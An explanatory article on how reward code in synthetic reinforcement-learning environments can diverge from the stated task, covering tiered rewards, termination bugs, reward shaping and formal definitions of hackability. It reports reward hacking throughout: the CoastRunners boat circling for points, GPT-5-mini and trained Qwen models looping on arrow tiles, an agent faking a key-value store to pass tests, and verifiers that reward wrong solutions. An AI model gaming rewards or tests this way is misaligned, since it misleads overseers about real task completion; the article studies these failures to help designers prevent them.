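# When reward code and the stated task disagree: specifying rewards in code and in natural language for synthetic training environments

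## What does it mean for reward code to disagree with the stated task?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Much of this training takes place in synthetic environments, which are simulated worlds or task sets that people, and increasingly language models, build for the purpose. Such an environment specifies the task in two ways. The stated task is a natural-language description of what the agent should do and sometimes of how the result will be scored. The reward code is a program that computes the reward. Training responds only to the reward, so where the two specifications differ, it pushes the agent towards the one in the code.

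### Basic terms

An environment keeps a state, which is everything about the simulated world that affects what happens next, such as where the agent stands and whether a door is open. At each step the agent picks an action, the state changes, and the environment returns a reward. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used programming interface for this loop. The interface's `reset` function puts the world in a starting state and begins an episode, which is one attempt at the task. Its `step` function carries out one action and returns the agent's new observation and the reward.

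The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities over the actions open to it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that for agents built on language models, the actions are mainly text that the model generates, and the model conditions on the history of the interaction because it cannot observe the full state.

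Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 1, this is the plain sum.

An episode terminates when something in the task ends it, such as success or failure, and is truncated when something outside the task ends it, usually a step or time limit. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a terminal state, a car may cross it at a speed that would wreck it a moment later, because the episode ends at the line. If an outside limit cuts the episode off, the agent has reason to drive as though the race will continue. A step limit can count as either. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats a limit that is part of the task as termination, and adds that the agent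 must then be able to observe how much time remains.

### A running example

The following task is an invented illustration; its numbers come from no experiment. An agent starts on the exit tile of a small grid world. It has to fetch a key, open a door, and bring the package behind the door back to the exit within 20 steps. The stated task includes a scoring rule:

> Score 0.2 for the key, 0.5 for the door, 1.0 for the package at the exit. Only the highest level reached counts, once.

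A competent run gets the key at step 3, opens the door at step 7, delivers the package at step 14, and scores 1.0. A run that opens the door and then wanders until step 20 scores 0.5.

The levels for the key and the door are reward tiers, which give partial credit for milestones on the way to delivering the package. In their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what to achieve, not how. Designers use tiers despite this advice because, without them, an agent that never delivers the package would get zero whether it had opened the door or stood still.

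Correct reward code for the rule could look like this:

```
on reset:
    level = 0.0
    steps = 0

on each step, after the action has taken effect:
    steps = steps + 1
    delivered = agent carries package and agent is on exit tile

    if agent holds key:   level = max(level, 0.2)
    if door is open:      level = max(level, 0.5)
    if delivered:         level = max(level, 1.0)

    finished = delivered or steps == 20
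    reward = level if finished else 0.0
    return reward, finished
```

The variable `level` stores the best milestone so far, and `max` keeps the tiers from adding up. The agent receives `level` once, when the episode ends, and nothing before then. The delivery test checks for the package as well as the tile because the agent begins the episode standing on the exit. Reaching step 20 counts as a proper ending because the limit is part of the stated task, so the agent's observation should include the step count. In the competent run, the function returns 0 thirteen times and then 1.0, so the undiscounted return equals the score in the text. *VisGym* (2026), a collection of environments for agents that handle images and text, uses the same pattern, with a `step` function that returns zero on every non-terminal step and the final score on termination.

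### Four parts that have to agree

A complete synthetic task usually contains more than a text and a reward function. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) lists four parts: an instruction in words, the starting environment, a reference solution known to be correct, and a verifier, which is reward code that checks whether the result of an attempt passes. This arrangement requires the builder to have access to everything. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which trains agents to operate websites, defines a synthetic environment as one where the builder controls the whole stack, from the web pages to the database and its contents. That control lets the builder define success as a condition on the final state.

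One task in *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the four parts as files. The instruction asks the agent to repair a Java program that reads a log of dated events and writes monthly counts to a report. The starting environment holds the log and the faulty program, which expects the wrong date format and numbers the months from zero. The reference solution is a short script that patches both faults. The verifier is a set of tests, including some that check that the report has five lines, no month is numbered 00, April 2011 shows three events, and the counts add up to ten.

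Nothing guarantees that these files describe the same task. Rana and Ivanov call this problem artifact drift and say it arises because authors create the parts separately and check only afterwards whether they agree. Generating the parts in sequence can also cause mismatches, because a condition can be lost or added at any stage. For example, *CrossEnv* (2026), a pipeline for tasks that span several applications, first executes a planned series of actions, then generates the instruction from the successful run, and then derives the checking rules from the task's objective and the recorded results.

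A single author for several parts does not solve this. Shen and colleagues describe a task that asks for a script to compress a set of project folders and write a report in JSON, a structured text format. The instruction lists what the report should contain, including counts and a status for each archive, but gives no field names. The tests required four exact choices:

| Part of the report | What the test required | What five independent attempts wrote |
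|---|---|---|
| Count of successes | `archived_successfully` | `successfully_archived` |
| Count of oversized archives skipped | `skipped_oversized` | `skipped` |
| Status of an entry | `ok` | `success` or `archived` |
| Name of an entry | `cli-tool.zip` | `cli-tool` |

GPT-5.4 failed the same two tests in all five attempts. The reference solution passed because the language model that wrote the tests had also written the solution and used the same names in both. The fact that the solution passed was therefore no evidence that either the solution or the tests matched the instruction. Shen and colleagues also asked the model that wrote the instruction to review it for ambiguity, but this consistently failed.

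The JSON case is a false negative, because a correct solution is denied reward. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task open to the opposite error, a false positive, in which a wrong solution is rewarded. The instruction requires a C program that watches a folder through a particular operating-system mechanism and updates its records in a particular safe way. The verifier checks only for a running process with the right name, the output files, and correct totals. A program written in another language that uses none of the required mechanisms could receive full reward.

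### Intent, text and code

To call either of these verifiers wrong, we have to judge it against either the instruction or what the designer intended. If the designer of the C task cared about the language and the mechanisms, the verifier needs to be fixed, but if the designer cared only about the totals, the instruction does.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for software written by AI agents. It separates what the people responsible want (intent), the recorded requirements, and the evaluator that accepts or rejects the work. Intent has no authoritative written form, since any attempt to write it down produces more requirements. The paper calls the gap between intent and requirements the requirement gap, which can arise by omission, ambiguity, conflict or change. In its example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple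 database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent reached six times the throughput and passed every correctness test without storing anything, because the benchmark used predictable values that the program could regenerate on demand. The specification had omitted the requirement that the program store the values users put in.

Krentsel and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for cases where the evaluator accepts work that violates the written requirements. They think this gap can in principle be closed for a fixed set of requirements and assumptions, but that nobody can in general certify that requirements capture intent. This is the practical reason to treat the gap between text and code as a separate problem. Both are written down, so a person or a program can compare them.

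From here on, a mismatch means a gap between text and code in which the agent earns reward for something the stated task does not ask for, or gets none for something the stated task allows. The term is broader than Krentsel and colleagues' evaluation gap, which covers only wrongful acceptance.

The stated task can be wrong even when the reward code matches it perfectly. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) describes an agent that implements a payment feature as instructed, after which customers pay twice. The user had only partly understood the job when writing the instruction. Reward code that matched the instruction would have given the agent full reward despite the double charge.

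### CoastRunners

The standard historical example has no written task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the informal goal.

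The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score still averaged 20 percent above that of human players.

In this example, the reward code differs from what the designers intended, but there was no stated task for it to disagree with. An instruction to finish the race would have created a mismatch in the sense above without changing the score the agent trained on. DeepMind (2020) interprets the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus along the way meant to make a goal easier to learn, which in this case changed the best policy into one that never reaches the goal.

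CoastRunners became a standard example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour that does not accomplish the intended task. Efroni (2026) considers the problem more important as agents become more capable and autonomous, and measures it in frontier models working on terminal and coding tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints, but describes the boundary as fuzzy because rewards and constraints together specify a task. In the running example, tiers that add up would be a flawed reward. A wall the agent can walk through to reach the package without the key would be a missing constraint, and the correct reward code above would still give that run 1.0.

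### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Take one environment and two reward functions, the true reward R₁ and the proxy R₂ that the agent trains on. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

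J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the coded reward and lowers the true one. In CoastRunners, π circles the lagoon and π′ finishes the race. When the text and code disagree, the scoring rule in the text serves as R₁.

A reward can leave out part of the task without becoming hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. If the proxy reward counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 under the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 under the true reward.

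That tolerance disappears once policies may involve chance. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the running example, suppose the reward code gives 0.3 for the key where the text gives 0.2, and is otherwise correct. Policy A always opens the door and stops, earning 0.5 under both. Policy B delivers the package in 30 percent of episodes and stops after the key in the rest. Under the text, B earns 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is less than A. The code raises this to 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which is more than A, so this one error makes the reward hackable.

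If the agent could only follow fixed plans in a world without chance, the same wrong digit would do no harm, because the possible scores of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 are in the same order as those in the text. Skalse and colleagues also showed that for a finite set of policies there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition on that theorem. The policies' visit counts, meaning how often they visit states and take actions, must not all lie on one line, even if two of the policies have different counts. If the counts did lie on one line, a second reward could only keep the policies in the same order, reverse the order or score them all equally.

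The definition is strict, arguably too strict by Skalse and colleagues' own account, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that knowing a pair is hackable does not show whether the trained policy does good or harm. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this test, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Giving 0.1 too much reward for the key is harmless on this test, since the best policy under the faulty code still delivers the package every time.

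## How do rewards for partial progress end up paying more than finishing?

The scoring rule in the running example gives 0.2 for the key, 0.5 for the door, and 1.0 for the package at the exit, and ends with "Only the highest level reached counts, once." Without that sentence, a programmer could turn the rule into at least four different reward functions. Under two of them, an agent that never delivers the package can earn more than one that delivers it promptly.

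### Four readings of one rule

Exclusive tiers give only the reward for the highest level reached, once, as the full text requires. Cumulative tiers add the reward for each level once. Per-step tiers give the reward for the level reached so far on every step. Repeatable tiers give a level's reward again each time its event recurs. The table shows the undiscounted return of three runs that all get the key at step 3 and open the door at step 7.

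| Reading | Delivers the package at step 14 | Waits at the open door until step 20 | Closes and reopens the door until step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cumulative | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Per-step | 5.3 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Repeatable | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

Very little code separates these readings. A program that computes the score once, at the end of the episode, could look like this:

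```
reward = 0.0
if package was delivered:    reward += 1.0
elif door was opened:        reward += 0.5
elif key was picked up:      reward += 0.2
```

Here `elif` means "otherwise, if", so at most one line adds a reward. If the programmer writes `if` instead of each `elif`, all three lines add rewards, and the competent run scores 1.7, above the stated maximum of 1.0.

An even smaller mistake in the code produces the per-step reading. The correct code for the running example ends with `reward = level if finished else 0.0`. If that line is shortened to `reward = level`, the competent run earns 0.2 on each of steps 3 to 6, 0.5 on each of steps 7 to 13, and 1.0 on step 14, for a total of 0.8 + 3.5 + 1.0 = 5.3. The run that waits at the door earns the same 0.8 and then 0.5 on each of fourteen steps, for a total of 7.8. Because delivery ends the episode, delivering one step sooner lowers the agent's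 total by 0.5. Delivering on step 19 earns as much as never delivering, and only delivering on step 20 earns more, at 8.3.

Repeatable tiers usually come from a missing flag:

```
if agent has just opened door and not door_paid:
    reward += 0.5
    door_paid = True
```

Without `door_paid`, an agent that opens the door at step 7 and then alternately closes and opens it receives the door reward seven times, for a total of 3.7 including the reward for the key. It could stop after the fourth opening and still deliver the package on step 20, but its total would be only 3.2.

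### When adding up is harmless

Cumulative tiers do little harm in this task because the agent must reach the levels in a fixed order. It needs the key to open the door and the open door to reach the package. The code's possible totals of 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.7 therefore rank outcomes in the same order as the text's 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The gaps between them differ, but this matters only when chance is involved, as with the wrong value for the key. Suppose one policy delivers the package with probability p and otherwise stops with the key, while another always stops at the open door. The first earns a higher average reward if p is above 37.5 percent under the text, or above 33.3 percent under the cumulative code. Between those two values, the code wrongly ranks the policy that sometimes finishes above the one that never does.

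The problem gets serious when the agent can reach tiers independently. Suppose the grid has three more doors that lead nowhere, the code gives 0.5 for opening each door, and 20 steps are enough to open all four doors or to deliver the package, but not both. Opening every door earns 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2, and delivering the package earns 1.7. In general, finishing earns the most only if the completion reward exceeds the partial credit the agent gives up to finish. Here the agent gives up 1.5 to gain 1.0.

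*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction for reward code written by language models. A one-time bonus for a milestone doesn't accumulate repeatedly but can still change which run gets the most reward, while bonuses on every step can directly favour longer episodes or delayed endings. In model-written rewards, the per-step pattern is also called reward flooding.

### Judging steps when the algorithm adds them up

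People make this mistake too, including people who know reinforcement learning. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training or research experience in the field design rewards for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and the reward per step for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

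Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy under a plain reward of 1 for every step without hunger. For 53 percent of participants, the submitted reward led to a worse policy in at least one arrangement of food and water.

The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest why. Of the participants, 83 percent ranked the states by how good each was to be in, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only, and −1.0 for being both. Each number looks reasonable as a rating of a single state, but the policy that maximizes total reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which gives a reward of 0.3 on most steps and avoids the risk of −1.0 on the walk to the food.

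Another participant warned that the agent would accumulate reward at the water instead of searching for food, but still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. This reward worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

The participants had one hour and one toy task, and most were doctoral students or advanced undergraduates, so the 53 percent is not an estimate of how often professional environments contain this error. But they didn't need to reward intermediate states, because every algorithm available to them could learn from the plain reward, and 97 percent added such rewards anyway.

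### Going round in circles

For decades, repeatable rewards have led agents to move in loops. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because it could repeatedly earn the reward for progress. The CoastRunners boat similarly circled to hit targets that reappeared.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether language models fall into such loops. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. One of these, Boat Race, is a circular track with arrow tiles that reward the agent for entering them in the direction of the arrow. A separate reward, hidden from the agent, measures progress around the track.

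Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells, repeatedly stepping onto an arrow tile to collect the reward. In the example Çağatan and Zhao reproduce, the model's reasoning includes a description of this oscillation, but the model continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps instead, with a hidden reward of 48.42 and an observed reward of 24.07.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The models scored near the minimum on both measures before training and looped after it. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about 22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for an agent that completes laps. The 14-billion-parameter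 run stopped before it fully converged.

The observed reward of 22 is close to the 24.07 that the larger model received for completing laps. The loop gave about as much reward as finishing and was easier to find, so it did not need to give more. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the training runs never sampled a policy that completed laps. A small bonus for more random behaviour changed nothing, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. They also tried finer credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration, without success, but they tested these in other gridworlds.

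The prompts described the grid and the available actions but not the goal, so this experiment, like CoastRunners, had no stated task. In one comparison, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what the Thinking model achieved without the instruction. They did not train a model that had been told the goal, so the experiment does not show whether training on the arrow reward would have undone the improvement.

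A repeated penalty can cause the opposite problem. In another of the gridworlds, Island Navigation, the agent loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends when it reaches either the goal or the surrounding water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water because they lost fewer points by dying quickly than by searching a long time for the goal.

### Why designers keep partial credit

Rewarding only completion avoids these problems, but a weak agent may never complete the task, and then training has nothing to reinforce. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) work this out for GRPO in *TEV*. If an agent succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Their rewards are then identical, so no attempt is above average and the agent learns nothing from the group. With groups of eight, this happens 66 percent of the time at a success rate of 5 percent,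 and 92 percent of the time at 1 percent.

Hu and colleagues checked this on a task that involves rebuilding a retail database from damaged files. They ran 24 groups of eight attempts, half with an untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half with a trained one. All 192 attempts received zero for completion. When they scored progress instead, the rewards differed within every group.

They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model with and without credit for progress and tested it on 18 long computing and mathematics tasks. Credit for progress raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.29. The share of tasks that the model fully solved at least once in five attempts rose from 0.06 to 0.11, or from one task to two. This result is therefore weaker evidence for partial credit than the arithmetic of failed groups.

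A third version of the training rewarded the model on every turn for its current level of progress. It also reached an average of 0.29 but solved only one task, and in more of its attempts the model ran out of context, the limited amount of text it can process, before submitting an answer. Per-turn rewards would be expected to make attempts longer. However, this version also left out the effect of each action on later rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of per-turn rewards.

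Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, had the same motive for partial credit. Their agent writes programs for competition problems, where the output must match exactly. In their benchmark of three existing models, between 1.3 and 14.3 percent of programs passed every test, and about a quarter of the failures printed nothing at all. They therefore defined a staged score:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
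| The program does not parse | 0.0 |
| It parses | 0.2 |
| It runs without an error | 0.4 |
| It prints anything | 0.6 |
| It passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

These tiers are exclusive, so their points can't be added together by mistake, and a correct program still scores highest. But a program that only prints "hello", whatever the problem, scores 0.6. The full reward weights this score at 0.6 and a security score at 0.4. The "hello" program is harmless, so it gets full marks for security and a total reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76 out of 1.0.

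Sijwali and Saha do not report that their model exploited this, and their pilot is too small to show whether it did. It used 20 problems, and the best version of the model passed at least one test on only one problem. That version produced valid syntax 60 percent of the time, up from 45 percent before reinforcement learning, but two other trained versions fell to 15 and 25 percent.

### Paying for changes in progress

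A flag such as `door_paid` prevents repeat rewards, but it does not keep tiers from adding up. It also would not help in the example with four doors, where the agent opens each door only once.

Potential-based shaping goes further. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough measure of progress. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus on top of the task reward:

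F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take γ = 1 and set the potential to 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent has the key, and 0.5 while the door is open. Opening the door then pays 0.3, closing it costs 0.3, and waiting pays nothing. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + ⋯ + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain in the sum. If the final potential is zero, as the guarantee requires in episodes that end, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence.

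Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that bonuses of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged, and traced some well-known shaping bugs to bonuses without this form. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states the result for episodes of fixed length, where shaping changes the expected return only by a constant. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ordering of policies stays the same even if the potential measures progress incorrectly, although a bad potential can misdirect exploration.

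*Length Value Model* (2026) lists two conditions on this guarantee that matter for language models: the bonus must use the same discount factor as the task reward, and the potential must stay fixed while the policy trains. If the designer keeps re-estimating the potential from the current policy, the standard guarantee no longer applies directly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The two positions are compatible if the code subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state that it added when the agent entered; otherwise the terms do not cancel.

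Potential-based shaping also doesn't solve the problem of failed groups. The bonuses add up to the same constant on every attempt from the same start, so eight failures still have identical totals. Hu and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the potential of the final state in the reward, a departure from the classical form that deliberately changes the objective.

### Spacing the tiers

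Another approach keeps per-step tiers but chooses the numbers so that waiting never pays. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, begin with three kinds of state: obstacles, goals, and the background in between. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the task. Their condition is

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the return from staying in the background forever, r_background × (1 + γ + γ² + ⋯). The goal has to be worth more than that, and an obstacle less. To see why this is enough, compare reaching the goal after t steps with reaching it after t + 1. The delay changes the return by

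γᵗ(1 − γ) × [r_background / (1 − γ) − r_goal],

which is negative whenever the condition holds. By the same calculation, delay is an advantage when the agent is heading for an obstacle. The per-step reading of the running example breaks the condition badly. With γ = 0.9, waiting at the open door forever is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and delivering the package pays 1.

Rewards that rank outcomes correctly can still produce a poor policy. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards for a standard grid world with lava, each ranking lava below background and background below the goal. In 90.5 percent of cases, the resulting policy was dominated, meaning another policy did at least as well at both reaching the goal early and avoiding the lava, and better at one of them.

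For more than three tiers, the condition becomes

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < ⋯ < r_k/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0.

All the rewards are now penalties or zero, and the agent escapes each penalty by moving to the next stage. With γ = 0.9, the penalty in the running example could be 111 per step before the agent has the key, 11 once it has the key, 1 once the door is open, and 0 after delivery. An agent that waits at the open door now loses 1 per step, and the penalty at each earlier stage is more than ten times the next one.

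The method's main limitation, also visible in these numbers, is that the penalties grow exponentially with the number of tiers. Zhou and colleagues scaled their rewards to lie between −1 and 0 for training with neural networks, and in one environment every tier above the third ended up within a millionth of zero. Performance there got worse with more than five tiers, and they suspect that the agent could no longer distinguish the upper ones. The rule also gives no usable spacing at γ = 1, which Hu and colleagues used, because 1/(1 − γ) is then infinite. It guarantees only that the policy is not dominated, so a designer who cares how much extra risk a faster route is worth still has to choose the numbers accordingly.

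### Putting success first

The strictest remedy is to give partial credit only to attempts that succeed. This removes the reason to stop early, but it brings back the groups in which every attempt scores zero. A compromise is to give failed attempts some credit, but always less than the reward for any success.

*Terminal-RSI* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopted this compromise after an audit of its reward. The paper trains agents on terminal tasks, where a verifier runs many checks and a final gate decides whether the attempt succeeded. The first reward was P/D, where P is the number of checks passed and D is a fixed divisor for each family of tasks, generally the 90th percentile of the number of checks per task in that family. This reward had no upper limit and no bonus for success. In a family with a divisor of 40, for example, a failed attempt that passed 44 checks would earn 1.1,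 while a successful attempt at a smaller task with 20 checks would earn 0.5.

In 4,352 audited attempts, failures received 50.09 percent of all reward. About 71 percent of the attempts were failures, so their share was large even though they averaged only 0.41 each, compared with 1.01 for a success. The 158 failures that scored at least 1 are better evidence that a failure could receive as much reward as a success. Forty-eight failures passed every scenario check that ran but failed the final gate.

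The replacement is

R = S + P / (P + D′),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and D′ is a readjusted divisor. The fraction always stays below 1, so every failure earns less than 1 and every success at least 1. When Yang and colleagues rescored the same attempts, the failures' share of reward fell to 28.72 percent and no failure reached 1. The average success earned 1.50 and the average failure 0.24.

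Rescoring old attempts does not show what an agent would learn from the new reward. Yang and colleagues trained with both rewards, and at the same training step, the version trained on the success-first reward scored higher on three of four benchmarks and 0.19 points lower on the fourth. They do not treat this as a controlled test and say a matched comparison of the rewards is still needed.

Even when every success scores higher than every failure, the reward can still favour a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose the divisor is 10. An agent that passes 30 checks in every attempt but never succeeds scores 30/40 = 0.75. Another agent succeeds in 40 percent of its attempts, passing 35 checks each time, and passes none in the rest. It averages 0.4 × (1 + 35/45) ≈ 0.71, so training would favour the agent that never succeeds.

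A lower cap on partial credit makes such reversals rarer. Hu and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success plus 0.25 × Φ(s_T), where the final potential Φ(s_T) lies between 0 and 1. They also make credit for each stage depend on the stages before it, so a correct summary built on a wrong table gets no credit. An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time and otherwise ends with a potential of 0.9 averages 0.33, while an agent that succeeds 25 percent of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.31. The less successful agent still scores higher, but Hu and colleagues show that with their cap this can happen only when the two success rates are less than 20 percentage points apart.

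## What goes wrong when the episode ends?

In the running example, an episode ends when the agent delivers the package or has taken 20 steps. The environment's reward code sets the reward for the last step. The learning algorithm estimates how much more reward would follow, which should be none if the task is over and some if an outside limit interrupted it. A mistake in either program changes what the agent learns, but comparing the stated task with the reward code can reveal only mistakes in the reward code.

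### Errors in the reward code

One easy error is to check the time limit too early:

```
steps = steps + 1
if steps == 20:
    return level, True

delivered = agent carries package and agent is on exit tile
...
```

On step 20, this function returns before it has checked for the package. The variable `level` still holds 0.5 from the door, so a delivery on step 20 gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.0. The code therefore gives full reward only for deliveries by step 19, although the text allows 20 steps. The error is easy to miss because deliveries on earlier steps are still rewarded correctly. *RestoreBench* (2026), in which agents repair failing power-grid simulations, settles the order of success and timeout in its definitions, which count an episode as a timeout only if it passes 2,400 seconds before reaching success.

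Reward code can also give rewards after the episode ends. In theory, a finished episode stays forever in a state with zero reward. In practice, Towers and colleagues forbid further calls to `step` after a terminal state until the program running the environment has called `reset`. The correct code for the running example relies on this rule but doesn't enforce it. If the calling program ignores `finished` after a delivery at step 14 and the agent stays on the exit tile, the code gives a reward of 1.0 on each of steps 14 to 20, for a total of 7.0. An agent still at the open door on step 20 would get 0.5 and could then deliver the package on step 25 for another 1.0, because `steps == 20` is never true again once the counter passes 20. Storing `finished` and raising an error on any later call prevents both problems.

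A third error is testing a condition at the wrong time. The running example scores the highest level reached, so an open door counts even if the agent later closes it. Code that checks only the final state would give that agent 0.2 for the key instead of 0.5. The opposite error is counting a temporary success when the text describes how things should be left. *OpenRUA* (2026), which evaluates agents that control robots, tests for success at every simulation step and keeps a success on record even if the state later changes. That rule suits an instruction to touch a target, but if the instruction were to leave a cup on a shelf, it would also accept a cup that the robot put there and then knocked off.

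### Rewards that favour ending early or late

Reward code can handle every ending as its programmer planned and still give the wrong ending the highest total reward. Suppose we replace the tiered reward in the running example with 1.0 for delivery and −0.1 for every step, a common way to encourage speed. The grid also has a pit that ends the episode with no further penalty. An agent that delivers the package at step 14 gets 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4. An agent that falls into the pit at step 3 gets −0.3, so falling in earns more than delivering the package.

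In general, let finishing at step T pay R, let each step cost c, and let a failure at step t carry a penalty P. Finishing earns more than failing only if

R + P > c(T − t).

Here the left side is 1.0 and the right side is 1.1, so a penalty of 0.2 for the pit would make delivery the best policy. That might not be enough for training. An agent that has not yet learned to deliver loses 2.0 by wandering until step 20, but only 0.5 by falling into the pit, even with the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed 1.7 to make wandering the better choice and perhaps lead the agent to the package. The language models that walked into the water in Island Navigation faced the same choice.

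Reversing the sign, so that each step earns +0.1, can make waiting better than delivering promptly. Delivering at step 14 earns 2.4, while never delivering earns 2.0 under a 20-step limit and 3.0 under a 30-step limit. The two are equal when the limit is 24 steps. Even under the 20-step limit, the agent does best by holding the package and delivering it on step 20, for 3.0. A misplaced time check would reduce the agent's reward only if it delivered on that last step.

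The two versions differ only by a constant 0.2 per step. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because it adds the same amount to every return. But when the agent can influence the length, the constant gives it an incentive to shorten or prolong the episode.

Researchers ran into this problem early in imitation learning, where a program learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In one family of methods, a second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns reward for raising D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. With either formula, the software implicitly assigns zero reward to every step after the episode ends.

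In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the positive formula and a discount factor of 0.99, these moves get rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48, for a return of 0.77. An agent that steps back to the first state once before finishing gets almost nothing for the backward move but collects the 0.30 twice, so its return is 1.06. To remedy this, they also learn a reward for the state after the end instead of fixing it at zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this does not handle tasks with several endings of which only some are successes.

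*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for this problem with a pair of tasks. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should continue, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop at once. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of one algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning, and averaged 15 runs of each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. Any of the three could have looked competent on a single benchmark that happened to suit its bias.

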